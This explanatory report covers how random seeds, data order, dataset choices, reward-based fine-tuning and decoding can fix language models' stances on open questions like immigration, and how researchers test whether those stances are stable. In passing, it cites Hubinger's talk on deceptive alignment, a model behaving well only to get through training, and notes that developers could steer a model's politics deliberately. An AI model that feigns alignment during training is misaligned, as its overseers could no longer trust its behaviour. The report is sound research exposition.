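# How arbitrary training choices shape the positions language models take on unsettled questions

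## What it means for training data to leave a question open

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which fragment comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Instead of writing the answers by hand, developers run a training procedure over trillions of words. The procedure adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the predictions are good. Nearly all the text that names the capital of France says it is Paris, so any competent training run produces a model that gives that answer.

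Other questions are unsettled, meaning that the available evidence and informed opinion do not fix one answer. Models often answer these questions consistently anyway. For example, a chatbot may lean toward "no" whenever users ask whether a country should stop immigration. The side a model takes when asked about an issue is its stance. That stance came from training, but it may reflect the balance of opinion in the text, the preferences of the people who rated the model's answers, or something as arbitrary as the order of the training documents. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by training the same model repeatedly, running controlled experiments on later stages of training, and comparing models that companies have released.

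### Thin evidence, conflicting sources, values

Philosophers of science use the term "underdetermination" for cases where the evidence isn't enough to settle on an answer. *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The shopper can't have bought six oranges, but could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. The entry also gives a scientific example. If children who play more violent video games are also more aggressive in the playground, the games may cause aggression, aggressive children may seek out the games, or bullying may lead to both. A model whose training text contained only such correlations would have no basis for choosing among these explanations, though better studies could still settle the question.

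Sources can also be plentiful and disagree. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, built a clean case by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a right solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million weights gave the right solution 59% of the probability that it spread over the right solution and all the possible wrong ones. When the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, the preference vanished. Across four model sizes the right solution got between 43.5% and 48.8%, and Krestnikov traces the shortfall below half to the slightly shorter text of the false solutions. (A false rule of a different construction did leave the right answer a little ahead, at 55.6% in the 86-million-weight model.)

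The corpus was split even though arithmetic is settled. A question can also be open in the world while the training text heavily favors one side. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that a corpus can hold more of one group's opinions than another's even when its developers mean to favor nobody. A model that follows such a tilt is reflecting its data, so a consistent answer to an unsettled question is not by itself evidence that the model settled on it by chance.

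A question can also be open because the answer depends on values, as it does with immigration. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "What is the current immigration rate?", a request for a fact, with "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", which calls for a normative judgment. Perfect statistics would answer the first question but not the second, because people who agree on every number can still weigh the interests of newcomers and residents differently. Real arguments mix facts and values, so a debate about immigration also involves claims about wages and crime, on which studies may be few or contradictory.

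### How a model is made, and where chance gets in

Before training starts, a model's weights are random numbers and its output is gibberish, so it has no stance on immigration or anything else. A random number generator computes these numbers from one starting number, called the random seed. The numbers look random, but the same seed always produces the same sequence.

Pretraining comes next and takes most of the time. The model works through a large corpus, which includes text about borders and refugees written from many sides, and learns to predict each token, a word or piece of a word, from the ones before it. Developers normally shuffle the corpus first, so chance also sets the data order, the sequence in which examples reach the model. The shuffled corpus for OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, contained about 3.9 trillion tokens, according to *Train Once, Answer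 All* (2025). Each update starts from the weights left by the previous one, so the final weights can depend on the sequence of updates (path dependence). Some teams give each source of chance its own seed. The pretraining runs in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) use a "train seed" for the starting weights and a "data seed" for the order.

The seeds are arbitrary numbers, not chosen for their effect on a model's positions. The Allen Institute used 42, 666 and 42069 for the runs it released of a late stage of OLMo 2 1B's training. The seed fully determines the order of the training text, so Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, could reconstruct that order and run the stage again with the same chunks of text in the same places, except for a small number that they swapped on purpose.

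Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given the question about closing the gates, it might produce an answer, five more questions or a newspaper comment thread. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers, raising the probability of each one given its prompt. Preference optimization, which has several forms, then uses comparisons or scores of answers. PPO uses human comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and then trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly. DPO skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. In GRPO, the model produces several answers to a prompt, and training reinforces those that score better than the rest. At these stages, people's example answers and ratings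 can directly affect whether the assistant supports immigration, opposes it or declines to choose.

Post-training adds new sources of randomness. When Liu and colleagues repeated their post-training with new seeds, the seeds changed the order of the training examples, the starting weights of LoRA (which saves compute by freezing the original model and training a small set of added weights) and the answers the model sampled during GRPO. Two GRPO runs on the same prompts can therefore sample different answers, receive different rewards and diverge.

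Even within training, papers differ in what the "seed" controls. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), it sets both the LoRA starting weights and the data order. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), it changed the starting weights but not the data order, because the setting was never passed to the shuffling code. Fixing every seed does not guarantee identical models either. The retrained image generators in *The FID Lottery* (2026) still differed slightly, because parallel chips do not always add numbers in the same order.

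The most direct way to measure the effect of chance is to train the same model many times, but this is expensive. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute's 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model took about 47 days of pretraining and 9 of post-training on a cluster of 1,024 processors, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million. Post-training is cheaper to repeat, but developers do not repeat it much either. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on OLMo 2, the previous model family, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports trials of five learning rates (the size of the step at each update) and one additional random seed.

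### Which choices count as arbitrary

A choice is arbitrary with respect to the immigration question if nobody made it for a reason that bears on immigration. Random draws are the clearest example. Underspecification means that good test scores leave some of a model's properties open. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) list seeds, data ordering and hardware among the arbitrary or opaque choices that can then determine those properties.

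A developer's choice can be arbitrary in the same sense and still be well reasoned. Ettinger and colleagues guided the development of their base model with a benchmark suite covering mathematics, code, science and general question answering. Better results on code are a good reason to choose one data mix over another, but they have no bearing on immigration, and the chosen mix may carry a different blend of opinion on that subject. Bhatia and colleagues saw this kind of side effect when they fine-tuned the same base models on two popular datasets. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic collection of tasks meant to teach models to follow instructions in general, raised the share of answers in favor of immigration. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, produced a high share of neutral answers instead.

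Sometimes, though, a person chooses the stance itself. Liu and colleagues took survey questions on which, for example, most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers, and built eleven training sets in which one party's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They did this as an experiment, but a company or a government could use the same method to give a model its politics deliberately. Such steering shows how far a stance moves when someone tries to change it, which gives a scale for judging the effects this report is about, those of random draws and of choices made for unrelated reasons.

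The line between accidental and deliberate influence is not always sharp. Suppose a developer picks a dataset because it improves coding, notices that it also tilts the model's answers on immigration, and releases the model anyway. The developer can no longer call the tilt an accident, even though they chose the dataset for reasons unrelated to immigration.

### Randomness in training and randomness in answering

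Chance also enters after training, whenever someone asks a model a question. The model outputs a set of probabilities for the next token, and the software usually draws from them at random. The coin-toss tests in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) illustrate both the probabilities and the draw. A model from ByteDance's Doubao family, asked in French to simulate a fair coin, returned heads 70% of the time. OpenAI's GPT 5.1, asked in Chinese, came close to even, at 54 to 46. Each toss was a new random draw, but the odds were fixed in the weights and stay the same until the developer changes the model.

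The same applies to questions about immigration. Suppose a model gives a supportive answer 80% of the time and a neutral one 20% of the time. A user may get the neutral answer by chance and a supportive one on asking again. But the 80% rate comes from training and is the same for every user of that model. Averaging over a million conversations removes the effect of chance in sampling but not in training, because all of them depend on the same training run.

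Researchers use the word "seed" for both the randomness in training a model and the randomness in sampling its answers. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), the seed controls only how a finished model samples its answers. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues average most of their results over three training seeds and report the spread between training seeds separately from the spread between evaluation seeds. The two spreads can be similar in size. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), the spread was 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points over three sampling seeds, depending on the model and the test, and 0.3 points over three training runs. These are mathematics scores and provide little evidence about stances, but they show that the size of a spread may not be enough to tell whether it came from training or sampling. A report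 that a result "varied with the seed" is therefore uninformative unless it specifies which seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* avoids this ambiguity by using greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable token, so any difference between runs must come from training.

### Stance and belief

Bhatia and colleagues define a stance as the explicit position a model adopts in response to a specific prompt, and they classify each answer as support, neutral or oppose. Since a model's answers to the same prompt can vary, they describe its position on a topic by the average probability of each stance across many prompts and several answers to each prompt. Under this scheme, a model that always declines to take sides on immigration has a definite, neutral position.

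"Belief" is fair shorthand for a model's stance only when the stance holds across different wordings of a question, since a single answer may echo the wording. Used this way, the word implies nothing about inner experience. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether the shorthand is justified. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. They asked about each case in 16 ways. Some versions asked for a probability, others for a decision or whether to take a bet at stated odds. They then inferred one hidden number per case, a degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put the held-back answers in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much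 worse.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) objects that beliefs in language models depend far more on context than those of people or animals, and that a model readily treats the description of a situation as a cue to play a role. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that larger models passed its consistency checks more often, which offers some reassurance. But the cases that Smolin and Wilder used all had a true answer, even if the model could not know it, and the immigration question has none. For value questions, "stance" is a safer word than "belief" until someone has varied the wording and found that the model gives the same answer.

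Suppose a model opposes closing the gates however the question is phrased. Would its answer change if its developer trained it again and changed only arbitrary choices? The developer could keep the same corpus, example answers and raters but change the seeds, so that the weights start at different values and the documents arrive in a different order. Or the developer could swap one fine-tuning dataset for another that teaches coding equally well.

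## Why models that fit the data equally well can disagree

A new random seed can change a model's stance on immigration only if training on the same data can produce more than one model. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. A network learns to sort pictures into two classes, and color and shape always go together in the training pictures. Suppose one class contains only blue squares and the other only red circles. Sorting by color and sorting by shape both classify every training picture correctly. They disagree on a red square, which the color rule puts with the circles and the shape rule puts with the squares.

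*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines the general problem. A training pipeline is the whole procedure that turns data into a finished model. It is underspecified if it could return many different models, with the same design but different weights, whose average error on new cases from the same source as the training data is close to the lowest that design can achieve. Developers normally check a model on cases set aside at random from the same data. In the example, those cases are also blue squares and red circles, so both rules get a perfect score and the check cannot tell them apart.

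Their epidemic example shows how far apart two such models can be. In a standard epidemic model, the forecast depends on how fast infected people pass on the disease and how long they stay infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at the transmission rate minus the recovery rate, which is one divided by the duration. The first weeks of case counts are only enough to estimate that difference. A disease with a transmission rate of 1.3 per day that lasts one day grows at 0.3 per day, and so does a disease with a rate of 0.4 that lasts ten days. But the model predicts that about 3% of the population will be infected at the peak of the one-day disease, compared with about 40% for the ten-day disease. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the same equations that they had used to generate their data, so the model was correct, but the forecast still depended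 on the starting guess for the duration. Epidemiologists can choose between such forecasts using outside evidence, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious, but no measurement of that kind would settle whether a country should stop immigration.

Retraining a model partly tests whether its stance comes from chance. Models trained in the same way should share a stance that comes from a slant in the corpus, but they may differ if the data do not settle the question. However, agreement does not prove that the data settled it. Hubinger says that networks trained on the colored shapes always learn the color rule, even though both rules fit the pictures equally well. Researchers call this kind of preference among equally good solutions an inductive bias. Ten retrained models that all support immigration could agree because of the corpus or because of an inductive bias of the training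 method.

### Counting conflicts between good models

Leo Breiman (2001) gave the name "Rashomon effect" to the problem of different models fitting the same data about equally well, after a film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. There are about 140,000 ways to choose 5 of 30 variables for a regression, and many of them usually fit within 1% of the best, but each gives a different account of which variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, with new random starting weights for each run, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

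*Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) argues that the problem has grown as models have improved, because the gains in accuracy came from networks with more weights and hence more ways to fit the same data. Better models might have been expected to reduce the problem, since a model that imitates nature closely enough might have to copy its inner workings too. In the 2020 experiments, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seed. Their accuracy on ordinary test images was almost identical, at 75.9% with a spread of 0.11 percentage points, but the seed substantially affected how well they classified pixelated images. The team found similar variation in medical models and in language models' sensitivity to gender.

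Two models can explain the data differently and still give the same answer to every question. For stances, what matters is how often the answers themselves conflict. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, use the term "predictive multiplicity" for conflicting predictions from models that perform almost equally well, and they measure it in two ways. Take a baseline model h₀ and let S be the set of models whose error rate is at most ε above the baseline's. Over n cases x₁ to xₙ, the share of cases on which some model in S conflicts with the baseline is the ambiguity:

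ambiguity = (1/n) × Σᵢ max over h in S of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

The bracketed term is 1 if the two models give different answers to case i and 0 if they agree. Discrepancy moves the maximum outside the sum, so that it measures the most answers that could change if the developer swapped the baseline for one other model:

discrepancy = max over h in S of (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

Marx and colleagues illustrate the difference between discrepancy and ambiguity with 100 cases in four groups of 25. Four simple classifiers tie for best, and each gets a different group wrong. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases, so the discrepancy is 50%. But no case gets the same answer from all four, so the ambiguity is 100%. On real data about whether defendants would reoffend, a model only 1% less accurate than the best one contradicted its predictions for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction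 depended on which such model was chosen.

The discrepancy also has a proven upper limit. Two models that answer yes or no can conflict on a case only if one of them is wrong, so the discrepancy cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, which is at most twice the baseline's error rate plus ε. If the baseline is wrong on 5% of cases and ε is 1%, no competing model can conflict with it on more than 11%. This limit applies only to cases with a recorded right answer. Even if a model answered every question about capitals and arithmetic correctly, the limit would not restrict how often its retrained copies conflict over immigration.

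Language models produce probabilities, so a yes-or-no count of conflicts can miss or exaggerate differences between them. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends both measures by counting a conflict only when two estimates differ by at least a chosen amount, δ. If δ is 10 percentage points, a model whose answers support immigration 60% of the time conflicts with a retrained copy at 45%, but not with one at 55%.

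Probabilities also limit how far good models can diverge on text like their training data, because a model scores best in pretraining when its probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. If a supportive sentence follows a phrase 60% of the time, the best prediction is 60%, and every model that has learned the phrase well should be close to that. Models can disagree more on a question that the corpus rarely contains in that form, such as a chatbot user's request for a verdict. The answer then depends on whether the model continues the text like a comment thread or like an encyclopedia entry, for example.

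Breiman suggested averaging many competing models as one remedy. Averaging makes predictions more stable and often more accurate, but D'Amour objects that an average of contradictory explanations is rarely the right explanation. It can also hide what the individual models do. If six retrained models always support immigration and four always oppose it, their average is a 60 to 40 split that none of the ten shows.

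### What fine-tuning does to a 60 to 40 split

Now suppose that a single base model has this split, with 60% of its answers supporting immigration and 40% opposing it. The developer fine-tunes it with rewards, as in PPO or GRPO. In the standard theory, training looks for the answer probabilities π that maximize

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π, π_base)

Here π_base stands for the base model's probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities, π, have moved from π_base. It equals the sum over all answers y of π(y) × log[π(y)/π_base(y)], and it is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets how much reward counts relative to this penalty, so the model stays close to its base when β is small and moves further toward high-reward answers as β grows.

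*EXACT* (2026) derives the solution in a few steps, though with β defined the other way up. At the best π, no small shift of probability from one answer to another can improve the total. The gain from adding a little probability to an answer must therefore be the same for every answer. That gain is

r(y) − (1/β) × (log[π(y)/π_base(y)] + 1)

where r(y) is the reward. Setting it equal to a constant and rearranging shows that log[π(y)/π_base(y)] is β × r(y) plus a number that is the same for all answers. Taking exponentials gives the formula that Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, use for the ideal fine-tuned model:

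π(y) = π_base(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when we divide one answer's probability by another's, so the new ratio of the two probabilities is the old ratio times exp(β × the difference in reward). If supportive and opposing answers earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and the split stays at 60 to 40, regardless of β or how long training runs.

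Now let β be 1 and let opposing answers earn 0.5 more than supportive ones. Their weight rises from 0.4 to 0.4 × exp(0.5), or about 0.66, while the weight of the supportive answers stays at 0.6. Dividing each by the total of 1.26 gives about 48% for the supportive answers, so the old majority is now a narrow minority. What matters is β times the reward gap:

| β × extra reward for opposing answers | Supportive answers | Opposing answers |
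|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.41 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 52% |
| 1 | 36% | 64% |
| 2.5 | 11% | 89% |
| 5 | 1% | 99% |

A gap of 0.5 shifts the balance only slightly at β = 1 but nearly eliminates the supportive answers at β = 10. Accordingly, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) find that the variety of answers that remains depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on how the rewards compare with the base probabilities.

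Rewarding neutrality does not remove a model's tilt toward one side either. Suppose the base model gives neutral answers half the time, supportive ones 30% and opposing ones 20%. If neutral answers earn 2 more points of reward at β = 1, they rise to 88%, and the supportive and opposing answers fall to about 7% and 5%. Of the answers that take a side, 60% are still supportive. A prompt that forces the model to choose a side might reveal this tilt.

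*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the base model in the formula as a prior, meaning a belief held before seeing new evidence, and the reward as the evidence. When two answers earn equal rewards, there is no evidence to favor either, so their relative odds stay as they were in the base model. If pretraining left an arbitrary split between positions on immigration, that split can therefore survive fine-tuning on unrelated subjects.

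Exact ties are probably rare, however, because a reward applies to a whole answer, including its length, tone and clarity. If supportive answers happen to be better organized, a reward for good organization favors support even when the raters have no view on immigration. The scores can also reflect preferences that don't come from the raters, since Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit value differences from the base models they start from.

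### How a tie breaks in practice

The formula describes a perfect optimum. As *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes, PPO and GRPO only approximate the objective behind it. The difference matters partly because training uses a limited number of sampled answers. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) isolated this effect in a toy simulation. The "model" was a list of 300 possible responses. Two groups of 20 were correct and started with equal probability. Each correct response earned a reward of 1, and the rest earned 0. At each step, the program sampled 8, 16 or 32 responses and updated the probabilities with a GRPO-style rule.

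The two correct groups drifted apart because the number of samples was limited, and they generally drifted faster when the sample was smaller. With unlimited samples they would have stayed equal. A group that appears more often in one batch is reinforced more, which makes it more likely to appear in the next. Li and colleagues then ran 900 trials, including some in which one group started smaller. In 92.4% of all the trials, one of the correct groups became so rare within 1,000 steps that a batch contained fewer than one example of it on average. Only 2.6% of those groups recovered over the next 200 steps, because training can't reward a response that no longer appears in the samples.

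If the two groups were supportive and opposing answers that raters liked equally, luck in the early batches could decide the model's stance, and another seed could produce the opposite one. The simulation shows that equal rewards do not guarantee a stable split, although it is far simpler than a language model, in which an update to one answer also changes the probabilities of similar answers.

When one answer starts ahead, luck may matter less. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that training to maximize average reward can favor the likelier of two equally good answers even without sampling noise. In their simplified setting, the log of the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes at the rate

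p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

where p is an answer's probability and a its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. Suppose a model gives supportive answers 48% of the time, opposing ones 32% and gibberish 20%. Gibberish earns 0 and everything else earns 1, so the average is 0.8 and both stances have an advantage of 0.2. The supportive side gets a push of 0.096 and the opposing side 0.064, so the original 60 to 40 ratio widens. The effect depends on there being worse answers to beat. If every answer earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and the ratio would not move.

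Sinha and colleagues argue that a penalty for diverging from the base model counteracts this pressure but needs careful tuning. Fine-tuning can therefore preserve an arbitrary split, exaggerate it, or replace it, depending on the rewards and on how closely training follows the ideal objective.

### From a split to a unanimous stance

The software that runs a model can also make it give the same answer every time, even when its probabilities are split. Greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest word, is still widely used, according to the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026). If the answer depends on a single word, with "yes" at 60% and "no" at 40%, the model always says "yes". After the reward gap of 0.5 in the example above, the split is 48 to 52 and the model always says "no", so a shift of 12 percentage points has reversed every answer. When models are close to an even split, a seed that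 moves "yes" from 51% to 49% has the same effect.

Greedy decoding does not always produce a model's majority stance. Suppose 60% of a model's answers support immigration, with 25% beginning with "Yes", 20% with "Absolutely" and 15% with "Certainly", while all the opposing answers begin with "No". "No" is then the most likely first word, at 40%, so greedy decoding selects it and the model goes on to argue against immigration. Studies that use greedy decoding to isolate the effect of training also cannot distinguish a 51% preference from a 99% one.

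Repeated sampling would reveal a model's split between answers if fine-tuning had preserved it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds that fine-tuned assistants often fail to reproduce a spread of answers when sampled one at a time, even when they can describe that spread. The paper attributes the failure to the model's own probabilities, which settings such as temperature can only reshape. An assistant that gives the same answer every time may therefore have been fine-tuned from a base model whose answers varied.

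### High and low path dependence

Whether a different seed would lead to a different stance depends on how much the path training takes affects the final model. Hubinger's talk contrasts high and low path dependence. If path dependence is high, runs of the same procedure can produce very different models, because what a model learns early affects what it can easily learn later. If it is low, similar procedures converge on essentially the same solution, the simplest one that fits the data, as the training method measures simplicity. Hubinger wanted to know how likely training is to produce a model that behaves well only to get through training, but the contrast applies to any property that good performance does not determine.

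Hubinger cites an experiment with BERT, an early language model from Google, as evidence for high path dependence. Copies fine-tuned on the same data sometimes performed alike on new kinds of cases and sometimes completely differently. Reinforcement learning (training on rewards) is also notorious for succeeding on one run and failing on another with an identical setup.

The evidence for low path dependence includes "grokking", in which a network trained on arithmetic performs erratically for a long time and then learns the exact algorithm. Another line of work compared ordinary training with repeatedly drawing random weights and keeping only the draws that fit the data well. The two methods tended to produce similar networks, which suggests that the route taken by training has little effect on the result. Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence, but he considered both low and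 high path dependence plausible and treated them as ends of a continuum.

Neither body of evidence applies directly to immigration. Arithmetic has a correct algorithm that every run can learn, but a value question has nothing comparable. The BERT result is closer because it concerns behavior that the data did not determine, but it comes only from fine-tuning a small model. Path dependence could also be low for a model's overall accuracy but high for particular opinions.

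If path dependence is high, a stance that appears halfway through training is likely to persist, and a small early intervention can have a lasting effect. If path dependence is low, later training may erase what the model had learned by then, and an early check will be a poor guide to the finished model.

If path dependence is high, two laboratories using the same corpus and recipe could release models that disagree about immigration, and a third laboratory trying to reproduce one of those models might have to copy minor details exactly. If path dependence is low, laboratories with similar data and methods should produce models with similar stances, and a disagreement between their models would suggest a difference in the data or the method. Users would then gain little by consulting several models, since any bias in the shared data would appear in all of them.

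Counting the outcomes of different random seeds may not settle whether training is path dependent, because nearly every seed might lead to one outcome while a small deliberate change reliably leads to another. For example, a developer could penalize large weights for the first hundred steps and then remove the penalty, leaving the network in a solution it would almost never reach from a random start. Even an outcome that chance would produce once in a quadrillion runs takes only about 50 yes-or-no choices to specify, because 2^50 is about a quadrillion. Some researchers would not call this path dependence, because the path training takes makes no difference in ordinary runs.

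The objection matters for explaining where a model's stances come from, whichever definition one prefers. Any choice that developers make for unrelated reasons, such as saving the best mathematics text for the end of pretraining, could unintentionally shift those stances. If 20 seeds all give the same stance, the seed has little influence under that recipe, but a slightly different recipe might still give a different stance.

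Another objection is that path dependence may come mainly from reinforcement learning. The pretraining corpus is fixed, so a model that leans the wrong way early on still gets the same later text as any other, and that text can correct the lean. In reinforcement learning, the model's own answers become its training material, so an early lean can reinforce itself, as in the simulation by Li and colleagues. On this view, changing the seed should matter less in pretraining than in PPO or GRPO. DPO and supervised fine-tuning on fixed examples should behave more like pretraining, unless developers collect new examples from the model during training.

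Theory shows that equally good models can disagree, but not how often they do on questions people care about. The fine-tuning formula takes the 60 to 40 split as given, so it can't be used to predict whether a second pretraining run would have produced a similar split or the reverse. The reward gap is also an input, and it depends on real raters and real answers. The degree of path dependence may change with scale. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models with different seeds grew more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did.

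## Testing whether a model's answer is a stable position

A researcher has to check that a model has a stable stance on immigration before asking whether a random seed produced it. If the model opposes restricting immigration when the question is worded one way and favors it when the question is worded another way, training has not fixed a position on the issue. A retrained copy that answers differently may then differ only in how it reacts to the wording.

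### Asking the same question again

The usual method is to change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the answer changes. A researcher can paraphrase the question, or list "no" before "yes" in case the model favors whichever option comes first. *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?* (2026) tests each of its 1,235 opinion questions with five rewordings of the answer scale and six orders of the options.

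Negating the question is a harder test, because a consistent model has to change its answer to keep its view. Suppose a model says "yes" 70% of the time when asked whether the country should stop immigration, and 60% of the time when asked whether it should let immigration continue. The first result suggests 70% support for stopping immigration, and the second suggests 40%. Their average, 55%, is a better estimate of the model's stance. The model also has a bias toward "yes", which it said 65% of the time across the two questions, whereas a model without that bias would average 50%.

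*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates stances from response habits, such as a bias toward yes or no, in ten leading models, using 18 moral dilemmas and about 1.35 million calls. On a scale from −1 to +1, the typical inconsistency between forms of the same dilemma was about 0.14, while each model's positions on the dilemmas spread across the whole scale. When a model departed from the consensus, it did so in every form of the question, which is consistent with the model having its own stance.

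Researchers also argue with the model, ask in another language, or replace the questionnaire with a task such as writing an essay or voting on a bill. A changed answer is harder to interpret in these tests than when researchers only swap the order of "yes" and "no", because the model may have a good reason to change it. The argument may be a good one, and a bill contains details that a general question leaves out. In *Position: Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues distinguish six kinds of moral consistency and argue that each has justified exceptions, if the model makes its reasons clear.

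### From forced choices to open answers

Much of the early work on political leaning used multiple-choice questionnaires, especially the Political Compass Test, whose 62 statements place a respondent on an economic and a social axis. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) criticized this practice. Its title refers to results that change with the prompt, as *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) recounts. *PReSS* (Kabir, Esterling and Dong, 2025) cites the same paper for a second problem, that fixed options limit what a model can say and so bias its choice. A model that would normally set out both sides of the immigration debate has to pick one, and its pick may reveal little about what it tells users.

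In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-Laden Questions?*, Moore and colleagues (2024) found less instability when they put 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to GPT-4o and several large open models. The answers were relatively consistent across paraphrases, translations and different uses, although fine-tuned models were less consistent about euthanasia than about women's rights.

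Later tests deal with the criticism in different ways. Kabir and colleagues let the model answer freely and then use a second model to classify the answer as agreement or disagreement. This removes the forced choice from the prompt but not from the scoring, because the second model still classifies neutral answers as one or the other. Other tests accept neutral answers, or keep the fixed options and measure how much the results change with the wording.

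### Issues on which either answer is respectable

*Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026) lets models answer neutrally and also avoids questions they could answer from a general political leaning. Its dataset covers issues that divide people within the same ideological camp and on which developed countries have chosen differently. For example, Germany has closed its nuclear power stations, while France still runs its own. New Zealand has legalized and regulated sex work, but Sweden makes it a crime to buy sex.

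The model answers on a five-point scale from support for one policy to support for the other, so it can express indifference but can't support both. The order of the policies is arbitrary, so a model that prefers nuclear power should still prefer it when the two policies swap ends.

Nikolaev found that models of all sizes rarely declared neutrality and often answered incoherently. A test that asks each question only once would therefore record a stance in nearly every case, including many that the model would not keep if asked another version of the question. On the issues where the models took stances, they agreed to a remarkable degree, which suggests a common cause, such as similar training data, more than chance.

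### Prompts that push in opposite directions

*VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) is a much larger test, with 114,745 pairs of prompts built from the sections of Wikipedia articles that cover criticism and scandals. In one pair, the first prompt asks the model to explain why it believes sweatshops are a net negative for workers, and the second asks why it believes they are a necessary and even beneficial part of economic development. A consistent model defends the same view in both answers or stays neutral in both, even if that means rejecting the premise of a prompt.

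Another model then rates each pair of answers from −2 for complete disagreement to 2 for complete agreement. If the model under test refuses both prompts, the pair gets a 2, and if it refuses only one, the pair gets a 0. The final score runs from 0 to 100:

score = 25 × (average rating + 2)

| Model | Consistency score | Share of answers that were refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 68.8 | 30.3% |
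| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3 | 6.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 42.9 | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | 24.6 | 0.1% |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 19.5 | 0.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (base model) | 7.4 | 0.1% |

In a January 2026 revision of the paper, Gupta and colleagues report consistency rates from about 10% to about 80%, with only Claude models reaching high levels.

Refusals explain part of Claude's lead, since a model that refuses everything would score 100. They cannot explain most of it for Claude Sonnet 4, which refused both prompts in only 2.4% of pairs, although almost a quarter of its answers were that it had insufficient information. Letting models reason at length before answering raised the large Qwen3 model's score from 42.9 to 57.4 but left Claude Sonnet 4's unchanged.

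The rating model is also imperfect. Gupta and colleagues checked it on pairs of answers they had written to agree, and it gave these 81.5 on average, compared with 99 from human raters. Scores in the high 60s are therefore closer to the practical maximum than they look. Swapping the order of the two answers typically moved a score by about 2.3 points, so the half-point gap between the two Claude models at the top of the table is too small to distinguish them.

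A low score on VAL-Bench does not necessarily show that a model lacks a stable position. A model may read "Explain why you believe" as a writing assignment and argue both sides, yet still give a steady answer to a plain question. The base model scored lowest because it supplied whatever reasoning each prompt asked for. Moore and colleagues found base models more consistent than fine-tuned ones, but the two findings are compatible. A paraphrase keeps the meaning of the question, while VAL-Bench's paired prompts ask for arguments on opposite sides, so a model that follows its prompt closely will pass a paraphrase test and fail VAL-Bench.

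### Arguing back

Kabir and colleagues tested whether models keep their stances under argument. They presented 19 economic statements from the Political Compass Test in three ways: alone, with a supporting argument, and in negated form with an argument against the original. A DeepSeek model wrote the arguments as rhetorical questions. The team called a stance unstable if it reversed under argument. They used greedy decoding, so nearly every reversal came from the change of prompt.

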